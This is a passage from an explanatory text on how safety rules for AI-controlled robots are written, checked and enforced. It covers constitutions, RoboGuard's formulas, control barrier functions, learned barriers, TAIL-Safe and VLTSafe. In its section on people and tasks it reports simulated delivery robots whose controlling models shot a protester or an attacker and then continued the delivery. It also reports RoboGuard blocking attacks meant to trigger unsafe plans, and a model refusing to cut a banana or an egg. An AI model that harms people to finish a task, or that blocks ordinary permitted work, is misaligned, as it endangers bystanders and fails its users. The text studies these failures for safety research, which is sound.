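How a rule is written matters even when the rule is a numerical limit. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote limits into models' instructions as text. In one example, the robot could lift 10 kg with each arm, had to use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and could lift nothing heavier. The models had to point to suitable objects in a picture, and an answer counted as a violation if any point fell on an object that broke the limit. Across 164 pairs of pictures and constraints, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

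The models were from September 2025, and the task was hard because they had to infer properties such as weight from appearance. A force sensor in the wrist would show whether an object is over 10 kg as soon as the robot began to lift it. Limits on things the robot can measure are therefore better written in ordinary code. Plain-language rules are more useful when nobody can list in advance everything they cover, as with "do not put anything flammable on the stove".

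### How researchers generate and score constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions from images, starting with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A VLM proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The VLM then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

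A program turned thousands of such rules into a constitution by going through them one at a time and keeping a rule only if the rules already kept did not cover it and it raised no ethical conflict. In an optional further step, a language model repeatedly invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to handle it.

Sermanet and colleagues scored the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Given a scene and an instruction, a model judges whether the instruction violates the constitution, and the score is the share of judgements that match human labels. Guessing gets about 50%. In a second, adversary mode, the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly. This mode tests how much of the guidance is in the text of the rules. The results below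 are for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, two rounds | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules drawn from images, ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

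The headline figure of 84.3% is an average over both modes. In normal use, the best constitution in the table raised the score by only 4.1 points over having none. That comparison is uneven, because without a constitution the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. Five rounds of amendment raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but amending Asimov's laws lowered their average.

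An accuracy of 87.7% means that about one judgement in eight is wrong. That accuracy may be worth having as a safety measure, but it is far from an invariant. The benchmark also does not test whether a robot's movements follow the judgement.

ASIMOV-2.0, the successor benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, added video and the test of written limits. Given a written description and four choices, three leading models picked the most likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. With video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury to within 0.75 seconds on average. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the knife rule allows only 0.2 seconds.

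The 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the model that directs the robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating constraints, triggering protective stops, keeping infeasible tasks away from the VLA, and asking people for help when a request or scene is unclear. Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and in tests of human proximity. Both *Evals* and Parada's announcement come from the model's developer. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient because it does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For example, even if a model reliably stops when a person comes too close, someone still has to set that distance for a given kitchen.

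### Turning general rules into formulas for one scene

An invariant is easier to write as a sentence but easier to check as a formula. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate sentences into formulas while the robot works.

Before deployment, a designer gives RoboGuard general rules such as "do not harm others" and a list of the robot's commands. As the robot explores, it builds a map in the form of a graph. The graph contains places and objects, including people, and its links show which places connect and from where the robot can reach each object. The language model receives the rules, the commands and the map, but not the user's request. It works through the rules in turn and writes formulas that mention only commands possible in this map. If the robot has one command, "go to", and the map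 has two regions, the formulas can refer only to going to region 1 and going to region 2. If region 1 is hazardous, the model writes

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_1)$$

RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and". A conventional program turns the combined formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each command it reads, and runs the planner's proposed commands through it. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, RoboGuard allows the plan. Otherwise, it substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula.

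In one demonstration, a user asked a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and the robot explored. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept it from driving at them. Similarly, a hand over the blue mug in the kitchen could produce the formula $\Box\,\neg\,\text{pour}(\text{blue mug})$, and a later map without the hand would not produce it.

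Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage enforces the formula whatever the planner proposes, but the proof does not cover the translation. RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans under attack from over 92% to below 3%, and the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In some scenes, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

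LTL limits what these formulas can express. For a rule against obstructing place $a$, RoboGuard's instructions suggest $\Box(\text{goto}(a) \Rightarrow \Diamond\neg\,\text{goto}(a))$, which means that a robot that goes to $a$ must later do something else. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot could stand in a doorway for ten minutes and still comply. The knife rule is a case where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may not suit such cases. They note that the design could use another formal language.

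### Wrong readings and missing context

A checker relies on a perception system to apply terms such as "person", so a perception error can make the checker's verdict wrong. Google DeepMind designed its robotics models to stop work when they detect a person in their operating area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls this feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Ravichandran and colleagues likewise concede that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures.

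The rule can partly account for measurement error by including a margin. If the distance estimate is wrong by at most 10 cm, requiring a measured distance of at least 0.6 m guarantees a true distance of at least 0.5 m. The invariant then covers only conditions in which the error stays within 10 cm. A margin doesn't help when the detector misses the person altogether, because "person" is then false and the rule allows the knife to move at any speed.

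The developer can reverse the default by replacing "a person is present" with "the robot has not confirmed that the area is empty". Steam on the camera would then slow the knife, though the robot would also sometimes slow down unnecessarily in an empty kitchen. This works well for missing information but not when the detector wrongly reports an empty room with high confidence, so the robot would also need a second sensor that fails in different ways.

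Leaving out context makes a rule restrict safe actions and permit dangerous ones. The knife rule slows the robot while it chops carrots beside someone who is in no danger. It also lets the robot drop the knife on that person's foot, because the rule stops applying once the gripper opens and no longer holds the knife.

Rules written as sentences have the same problem. In live tests, a model using one of Sermanet and colleagues' constitutions objected to cutting a banana, because a rule protected fragile items, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree. They also point out that a strict reading of Asimov's First Law, which forbids injuring a human, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery.

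Their process amends the First Law to allow for minimising harm. This gives a better answer in the surgery case, but a program can no longer check the rule by comparing readings with thresholds, because the check now requires weighing one harm against another. Ten rounds of amendments also increased one set of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to almost 298,000, which is too long for most people to review. For the knife, it is better to add a specific condition, such as counting it as held until it is resting on a surface.

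### A blocked exit and a distance rule

Suppose a fire alarm sounds while the kitchen robot is standing in the only doorway. Two people are waiting 1.2 m away. The robot has wheels and there are stairs behind it, so it can clear the doorway only by rolling into the kitchen past them. At 0.2 m/s this takes four seconds and brings it within 0.6 m of one of them. Let $x$ be the distance from the robot's body to the nearest person. It has two rules:

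$$D = \Box(x \ge 1) \qquad E = \Box\big(\text{alarm} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]}\neg\,\text{blocking}\big)$$

If the robot stays, it breaks $E$, and if it moves, it breaks $D$. When both rules are absolute, a checker must reject both plans, and the robot falls back on its default. If the default is to stand still, the people cannot get out. RoboGuard's design does not resolve this kind of conflict. It gives the safety rules priority over the planner's proposed plan, but it joins the rules with "and" and does not rank them, so no plan is acceptable when the rules are incompatible.

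Ranking $E$ above $D$ gets the robot out of the doorway. But a ranking that only counts violations treats passing at 60 cm and passing at 5 cm alike, because both break $D$. Comparing the margins (−0.4 m and −0.95 m) would distinguish them. The order must also suit every situation. During a false alarm, with a toddler on the floor beside the robot, most people would want $D$ to come first.

The most familiar ranked rules are Asimov's laws, and Sermanet and colleagues recall a story in which those laws fail. A robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place ends up circling the place, caught between obedience and self-protection. The laws put obedience first, so a strict ranking would have sent the robot to the fuel. The robot gets stuck because it balances the laws against each other.

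A third option is to write the exception into the distance rule:

$$D' = \Box\big(x \ge 1 \;\vee\; (\text{alarm} \wedge \text{clearing} \wedge x \ge 0.4 \wedge u \le 0.3)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the robot's speed and "clearing" means moving out of an exit. The robot can now pass at 0.6 m and 0.2 m/s without breaking either rule. Both rules remain invariants, whereas the ranking makes $D$ only a preference, which the robot sets aside in an emergency.

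The list of exceptions will never be complete, so the developer still needs a ranking for cases nobody listed. For example, if someone has collapsed and the only way past leaves a gap of 30 cm, the conflict returns. Exceptions also give people a reason to lie. "Alarm" should mean a signal from the building's alarm system, because otherwise anyone could get the looser limit by shouting "fire".

### Who may change a rule

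Different workplaces need different rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they removed the rule against entering hazardous areas. Sermanet and colleagues note that freezing when people are around may suit a factory robot, while a hospital robot may need to work close to people. They recommend that people review a generated constitution carefully before use, and expect users to add and remove rules to suit their settings.

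In RoboGuard, the designer sets the rules before deployment, and the model that interprets them never sees the user's request, so someone talking to the robot cannot edit the rules directly. Even if residents are allowed only to tighten rules, a stricter threshold needs a fresh check against the other rules. For example, raising the minimum distance in $D$ from 1 m to 1.5 m would make conflicts with the exit rule more common.

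EU law treats some changes as more serious than others. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements for design and construction, and Annex I, Part A, lists products that need third-party assessment. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to a European Parliament summary. A person detector that is sold separately to stop robot arms, and keeps learning after sale, would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a detector whose weights are fixed before sale.

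The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. Lowering the knife rule's threshold from 0.5 m to 0.3 m would be a digital change that increases a risk. It would count as substantial only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it required certain additional protection, such as new guards that involve changing the safety control system. A manufacturer that offers owners a fixed range of settings has planned for changes within that range.

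The Regulation would probably cover a robot in a restaurant kitchen, but it might not cover one in a private home. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment.

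## Keeping the robot inside a safe set

The threshold in a distance rule has to be enforced while the robot moves. Computing a margin from a recorded run, as in the knife example, reveals a violation only after it has happened. To prevent violations, control engineers define a safe set of states and, at every moment, allow only commands that keep the robot inside it. They can then prove forward invariance, which means that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. But the proof applies to equations that model the robot and its surroundings, so it protects people only if the real kitchen behaves as the equations predict.

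### Nagumo's boundary condition

Engineers usually describe the safe set $S$ with a function $h$ of the physical state $s$, where $S$ contains exactly the states with $h(s) \ge 0$. (This $h$ is unrelated to the harm indicator $h(a, s)$ in the kettle example.) For example, if the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the nearest person, we can use $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. This $h$ is zero when the robot is exactly 0.5 m away and negative when it is closer.

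In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found an exact test for whether a system can leave such a set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it as

$$S \text{ is forward invariant} \iff \dot h(s) \ge 0 \text{ whenever } h(s) = 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes over time. A robot that moves continuously can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, so engineers need to check only the boundary. For the distance rule, the distance must not be shrinking at the moment when it is exactly 0.5 m.

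One of the test's two technical conditions is that $h$ must have a non-zero slope at the boundary. An engineer could describe the same set with $(d - 0.5)^3$, but its rate of change at 0.5 m is zero at any speed, so a robot driving straight at someone would pass the test.

The other condition is that each state has only one possible future. The equation $\dot h = -\sqrt{|h|}$ passes the test, because $\dot h = 0$ when $h = 0$. But one of its solutions, $h = -t^2/4$, starts on the boundary and leaves the set. Engineers exclude such cases by requiring the system to be Lipschitz continuous, which means its rate of change varies by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state.

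Other mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result, and control engineers later built on it. In *Set invariance in control*, Blanchini (1999) discusses invariant sets alongside stability and control under constraints.

On its own, the boundary condition makes a poor controller, because it would let the robot rush towards a person at full speed and then require it to stop instantly at 0.5 m. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that controllers of this kind are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Some earlier methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in the set, which is too strict because a robot on the far side of the kitchen could then never move closer to a person.

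### The barrier inequality

Control barrier functions are a compromise between these extremes. The robot may approach the boundary, but its permitted speed falls as it gets closer:

$$\dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

Here $a$ is the command and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In the general version, any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero when $h$ is zero can replace $\alpha h$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state in the region has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality.

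To see why this keeps $h$ from becoming negative, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0$$

The product $e^{\alpha t} h$ therefore never falls below its starting value, which gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot's distance from the half-metre line takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve.

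For a person standing still, $\dot h$ is the rate at which the robot changes the distance. At 1.0 m, $h = 0.5$, so the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.6 m, $h = 0.1$ and the limit is 0.2 m/s. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the limit at 1.0 m would be 0.25 m/s. A very large $\alpha$ lets the robot rush in and stop suddenly again.

The inequality is no stricter than necessary. Ames, Xu and their co-authors proved that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set with a suitable $h$, then $h$ satisfies the general version of the inequality on that set.

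### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter applies the inequality to whatever the policy proposes. If $a_\pi$ is the policy's command, the filter sends the motors the solution of

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

The filter sends the permitted command closest to the policy's command. If the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

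Suppose the robot is 0.6 m from a person and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards them and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. Its only inputs are the command and the state, so engineers can put the same filter after a hand-written controller or a VLA.

With a single inequality and no limits on the command, a short formula gives the answer. Once the engineer adds motor limits or a second person, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, in every control cycle. The program can also include a performance goal, which Ames and colleagues treat as a soft constraint, with safety as a hard one. In their car-following example, the driver sets a cruising speed faster than the car ahead, and the car drives below that speed when necessary to keep the gap.

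The filter can also leave a robot stuck. If a person stands exactly between the robot and the sink, the policy keeps commanding the robot straight ahead and the filter keeps slowing it, so it comes to rest near the half-metre line. In this simple case, a small sideways push may free it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a worse problem, in which the robot returns to the same stopping point after a small push, so it keeps its invariant but never finishes its task.

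### A moving person, a wall and a sensing error

When the person moves too, both movements change the distance. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s and is 0.7 m away. Let $r$ be the speed at which the robot retreats. Then $\dot h = r - 0.5$ and $h = 0.2$, so the inequality becomes

$$r - 0.5 \ge -0.4$$

The robot must retreat at 0.1 m/s or more. If a wall is behind it, it can't, so no permitted command exists. The person crosses the half-metre line 0.4 seconds later.

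Changing $\alpha$ does not solve this. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the robot could stand still at 0.7 m, but at 0.5 m it would have to back away as fast as the person walks, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Two people approaching from opposite sides cause the same problem even without a wall.

The optimisation problem then has no solution, and the robot does whatever the engineer chose as a default. Stopping is usually a sensible default, but it does not preserve the invariant. The engineer could keep the robot out of places where it cannot retreat, or leave people who walk right up to it out of the covered range. The engineer could also weaken the rule to "never move towards a person who is within 0.5 m", which a stationary robot satisfies.

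If the measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the filter needs the same 10 cm margin as the knife rule, so it should use $h = d_{\text{measured}} - 0.6$. This value is never higher than the true $h$, so any command that satisfies the inequality with this value also satisfies it with the true $h$.

| Measured distance | Situation | With exact sensing | With an error of up to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
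| 1.0 m | Person standing still | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | Person standing still | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s | No approach |
| 0.7 m | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s | Retreat at 0.1 m/s or more | Retreat at 0.3 m/s or more |
| 0.7 m | The same, with a wall behind the robot | No permitted command | No permitted command |

The values in the last column are still calculated using the person's true walking speed. If the filter's estimate of that speed can also be 0.1 m/s too low, the required retreat speed in the third row rises to 0.4 m/s.

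### What the theorem assumes

Ames and colleagues prove, as their main result, that if $h$ is a control barrier function with a non-zero slope on the boundary of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the inequality makes that set forward invariant. In a kitchen, however, each of the theorem's assumptions can fail.

**Dynamics.** The filter calculates $\dot h$ from a model of how the robot responds to commands. Livesay (2025) notes in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* that a model of a real system can only be an approximation. Suppose the wheels slip on a wet floor and the robot moves towards the person up to 0.1 m/s faster than the model predicts. The filter then ensures only that $\dot h \ge -2h - 0.1$, which allows $h$ to fall to $-0.05$, so the robot can come within 45 cm of the person. The violation is limited because the filter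 commands a retreat whenever $h$ is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies barrier functions under such disturbances.

**Sensing.** As with the knife rule, a margin does not help if the robot fails to detect a person. People can also appear suddenly. If someone steps through a door 0.4 m from the robot, the state is already outside the safe set. The inequality then requires the robot to retreat at 0.2 m/s or more, which moves it back towards the safe set but does not undo the violation.

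The gaps between readings matter here too. A robot that is 1.0 m away and keeps moving at its permitted 1.0 m/s for 0.6 seconds before the next reading ends up 0.4 m from the person. Filters that work in steps therefore use a discrete version of the inequality,

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \kappa)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

which limits the fraction of $h$ that the robot can use up in one step.

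The example so far assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. Real motors produce forces, and a force changes the speed only gradually, so the command has no immediate effect on $\dot h$. Ames and colleagues handle this by applying the inequality twice. With $\alpha = 2$, let $\nu = \dot h + 2h$ and require $\dot\nu \ge -2\nu$. If $\nu$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, so the original inequality, $\dot h \ge -2h$, continues to hold.

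This can require more braking than the robot can produce. At 1.0 m from a stationary person, with an approach speed of 0.8 m/s, $\nu = 0.2$ and the robot must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. If it can manage only 1 m/s², no permitted command exists. But the robot needs only 0.32 m to stop and has 0.5 m available, so the state is not dangerous and the problem is that this $h$ is unsuitable for this robot.

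**A valid $h$.** The inequality must have a solution in every state in the region, which is a property of $h$, the robot and the room together. One way to construct a suitable function starts with a backup manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible. The value of $h$ in a state is then the smallest margin that would occur if the robot began the manoeuvre now. For a robot approaching a stationary person,

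$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} - 0.5$$

where $v$ is the approach speed and $b$ the braking rate. This gives the same kind of smaller safe set as the kettle example. In the state just described, $h$ is 0.18, so the robot is inside the set. Under some smoothness conditions, Ames and colleagues prove that such an $h$ is a control barrier function and that the backup manoeuvre is always a permitted command.

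For more complicated robots, an engineer may have to simulate the manoeuvre from each state, which becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. Conditions such as "the mug is about to tip over" are also hard to write as a formula. Researchers have therefore tried to learn $h$ from data.

### Learned barriers and what they guarantee

A neural network trained as a barrier function may satisfy the inequality at the states in its training data and violate it between them. Strong and colleagues close these gaps with a proof. They record single steps of a system, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. They then divide the state space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) whose corners are the recorded states, and learn a function $W$ that is linear on each triangle and at most zero inside the safe set. At each corner, $W$ must satisfy

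$$W(s^+) - \gamma\, W(s) + bLc < 0$$

where $s^+$ is the next state and $\gamma \ge 0$ is a learned factor for that triangle. The last term covers the points between the corners. Two points in a triangle of size $c$ lead to next states at most $Lc$ apart, where $L$ is the system's Lipschitz constant. If the slope of $W$ is at most $b$, the value of $W$ then differs by at most $bLc$. Satisfying the condition at the corners is therefore enough for the whole triangle.

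This guarantee is deterministic and requires no formula for the dynamics, but it does require a value of $L$ at least as large as the true one. Strong and colleagues point to methods for estimating $L$ from data, but the proof no longer applies if the estimate is too low. Contact with objects is a particular problem because a tiny difference in the state can have a very large effect. For example, a mug may fall off the counter if the gripper barely touches it, but stays where it is if the gripper narrowly misses.

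Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated systems with two state variables. In one test, the safe set was larger than one from a standard model-based method. In another, it came close to the largest set that any controller could keep invariant. Scaling up is difficult because recent methods can divide spaces of only up to about 17 dimensions. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint), and a single person's position and velocity add six more, for a total of 20.

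Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn the barrier by watching an expert, without records of the expert's commands or labels for safe and unsafe states. Their method trains a network to distinguish the states an expert visits from those a learning robot visits, and requires the network to have the form of a barrier inequality. It treats all of the expert's states as safe and all of the learner's as unsafe. This is convenient but crude, since a learner can also visit safe states that the expert had no reason to visit.

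They report fewer collisions in simulated navigation and also tested the method on a real obstacle-avoidance task. These results are empirical, and although the training objective contains the barrier inequality, nobody has verified that the learned function satisfies it in every state.

Other filters learn a barrier function over a latent space, the list of numbers a network produces when it compresses camera images. This could help with hazards that are easier to recognise in an image than to write as a distance, such as a bag about to spill. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes such filters as having probabilistic certificates and often requiring a learned model of how the representation changes over time. A probabilistic certificate is a mathematical result that still leaves some chance of failure. The representation must also preserve the relevant facts. If steam hides a hand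 and the network produces the same numbers with and without the hand, no barrier function over those numbers can distinguish the two scenes.

### TAIL-Safe on a real arm

TAIL-Safe gives up the proof to work with an existing camera-based policy and without a model of the dynamics. Ahmed and Begum define safety as whether the robot will complete the task the way it learned from demonstrations. Their main examples of harm are a broken glass and a failed medication delivery, so the results do not show that people near the arm are safe.

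The system scores each state and action on three criteria: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network, which Ahmed and Begum call WeightNet, sets the weight of each criterion at each stage. Visibility is important as the arm approaches an object, for instance, but the gripper blocks the view once it closes.

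A second network estimates the worst combined score that will occur during the rest of the run. Its training target is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \min\big(g(s_t, a_t),\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big)$$

where $g$ is the current combined score and $\gamma = 0.99$. Using the minimum means that a good grasp later cannot compensate for a dropped glass now, as it could if the scores were added up. The robot carries out an action if $Q \ge 0$. Otherwise, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises $Q$, and halts if ten steps are not enough.

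Training requires examples of failure, which would be expensive and dangerous to collect on a real arm. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a realistic visual simulator from 100 photographs and ran the policy about 500 times per task, with disturbances that made roughly 40% of the runs fail. They then tested TAIL-Safe in simulation and on a Franka Emika arm, a seven-joint research robot. One task was to pick a particular sweet from a cluttered table, and the other was to place an object in a bowl.

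| Setting | Task | Trials per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Picking a sweet | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Simulation | Placing in a bowl | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Real arm | Picking a sweet | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Real arm | Placing in a bowl | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, though some details are unclear. For example, 25.0% of 50 trials and 23.3% of 200 are not whole numbers of successes. Even 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The result also covers only objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees, in lighting that keeps them visible. Ahmed and Begum report that predictions become unreliable beyond those limits, and that the simulator had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures.

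Ahmed and Begum's comparison with other methods shows that a method can detect unsafe states well and still fail to correct them. A barrier function learned as a simple classifier identified unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe did. But its output was nearly flat across 97.4% of the unsafe states, so it gave little indication of which way to move, and it corrected the action successfully in only 6.9% of cases. They counted a correction as successful if their own $Q$ function rated the new action as safe, which probably favours their method. A third approach, which looks for disagreement among five copies of the policy, was little better than guessing because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

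Ahmed and Begum state that their result is a measurement. They call it an "empirical safe set" because, without a model of the dynamics, they cannot show that a correction moves the robot back inside. Their correction step is inspired by Nagumo's condition but does not satisfy its requirements.

### VLTSafe and the choice of constraints

All these filters enforce a constraint that someone has already chosen, but the right constraint often depends on the objects. A robot arm may push a sponge aside but should not touch a wine glass. *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers* (Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy) presents VLTSafe, which uses a vision-language model to choose the constraint.

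At the start of each task, GPT-4o receives one image and a task description. For each object, it selects an option from a fixed list: no contact, gentle contact, any contact, or do not move over it. It also chooses between two places to put the object the robot is moving. Ordinary code turns each answer into a geometric condition, and a separate learned policy carries out the task under those conditions. Unlike RoboGuard's language model, which writes formulas, GPT-4o can only pick from options whose mathematical meaning engineers have already fixed.

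The researchers train the policy with reach-avoid reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching the goal without ever entering a forbidden state. An exact solution would come with a guarantee, but it is impossible to compute with so many objects. The learned approximation has no guarantee, so the results are again empirical.

The test task was to pull a cereal box quickly from under another box on a cluttered table and put it in a goal area. In simulation with six objects, all fragile, the policy completed the task safely in 95.5% of runs. When each object had a randomly assigned constraint, safe completion fell to 78.5%, and the upper box moved too far in 11.5% of runs. When Saxena and colleagues increased the number of fragile objects from six to twelve, safe completion fell by 29%.

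The constraints in the 78.5% test were random, so that figure measures how well the policy satisfies the constraints it receives, not how often GPT-4o chooses the right ones. If GPT-4o labels a porcelain mug as soft, a policy that satisfies every constraint may still knock it over.

Saxena and colleagues also ran the policy on a real Franka arm without further training. In a scene with eight objects, GPT-4o chose the goal area with soft toys over the one with a porcelain mug. The arm brushed against a plush toy, which was allowed, and moved up and over a bowl. This shows that the approach can work on hardware, but it does not establish a failure rate.

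The fixed list makes the model's choice easy to check, but it limits what the robot can avoid. None of the four options covers a hot surface that the gripper can safely touch but a plastic box can't safely rest on. VLTSafe also keeps the same constraints for the whole task, so if a child puts a hand on the table after GPT-4o has looked at the scene, the policy receives no constraint for the hand.

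## Distribution shift and the range of environments an invariant covers

VLTSafe and the other methods for keeping a robot in a safe set can fail when the scene changes, because they rely on conditions staying close to those their developers assumed or sampled. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations developers used to train or calibrate a policy and the situations in which the robot uses it.

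A behavioural invariant must hold in every environment it covers, however rare that environment is. If the kitchen robot keeps its knife rule in every covered kitchen, it does so whether toddlers live in 1% of those kitchens or half of them. But the evidence usually comes from a sample of kitchens, and a sample with few toddlers is weak evidence about homes with them. Distribution shift can also take the robot into environments that the developer's claim doesn't cover.

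### Four kinds of shift

Steam or a knocked camera mount changes a robot's camera images while the room itself stays the same. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes small tests of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms on eight layouts. The model succeeded on all eight when the researchers turned the camera images upside down, on six when they removed the head camera's view, and on three when they left only the right wrist camera. The difference may arise because turning an image upside down preserves all its information, while removing a camera loses some, but the counts alone cannot establish this.

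The same command has a different effect when the floor is wet or the kettle is fuller. In the same tests, the researchers reversed the axes of the arm's movement commands, so the arm moved in the opposite direction to the one requested. The model succeeded on four of the eight layouts.

**People and tasks.** People can do something new even when the cameras and motors work as expected. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. Its only task was to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Three other models never shot anyone.

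A change to the policy can shift the distribution of states the robot visits, even if nothing in the kitchen changes. Suppose engineers measure a person detector's error rate while the robot carries kettles along the back wall. An updated policy takes a shorter path beside the table, where people are closer and partly outside the camera's view, so the old error rate no longer applies. A safety filter can have the same effect because it changes the robot's commands and therefore where the robot goes.

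A covered range should specify all four. "Any home kitchen" describes the room but leaves out the floor's grip, the behaviour of visitors and the version of the policy.

### Finishing the task and keeping the rule

Research on robustness mostly measures whether a robot still completes its task after a shift. Whether it keeps an invariant is a separate question.

| | Invariant held | Invariant broken |
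|---|---|---|
| **Task finished** | The robot fills the mug with every hand well clear | The robot fills the mug and splashes the hand beside it |
| **Task failed** | The robot loses sight of the mug and stops with the kettle upright | The robot drops the full kettle next to somebody's feet |

A shift can move a robot from any of these cells to any other. A robot that stops whenever the scene looks unfamiliar keeps the invariant but succeeds less often. If it continues instead, its success rate may stay the same while people get hurt. In Kezin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 continued its delivery after shooting the protester.

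A humanoid benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis also separates task performance from safety to some extent. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes nine models controlling a simulated humanoid in rooms with new layouts and lighting. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse without moving them. None got any laundry into the washing machine, which is a poor result but not a dangerous one. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once despite having information that it was fragile. The seven included GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the benchmark's highest overall score.

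### A change in the middle of a task

Most robustness tests change the scene before the robot starts, but in a kitchen, somebody may move the mug while the arm is reaching for it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies in simulation with changes made during the task.

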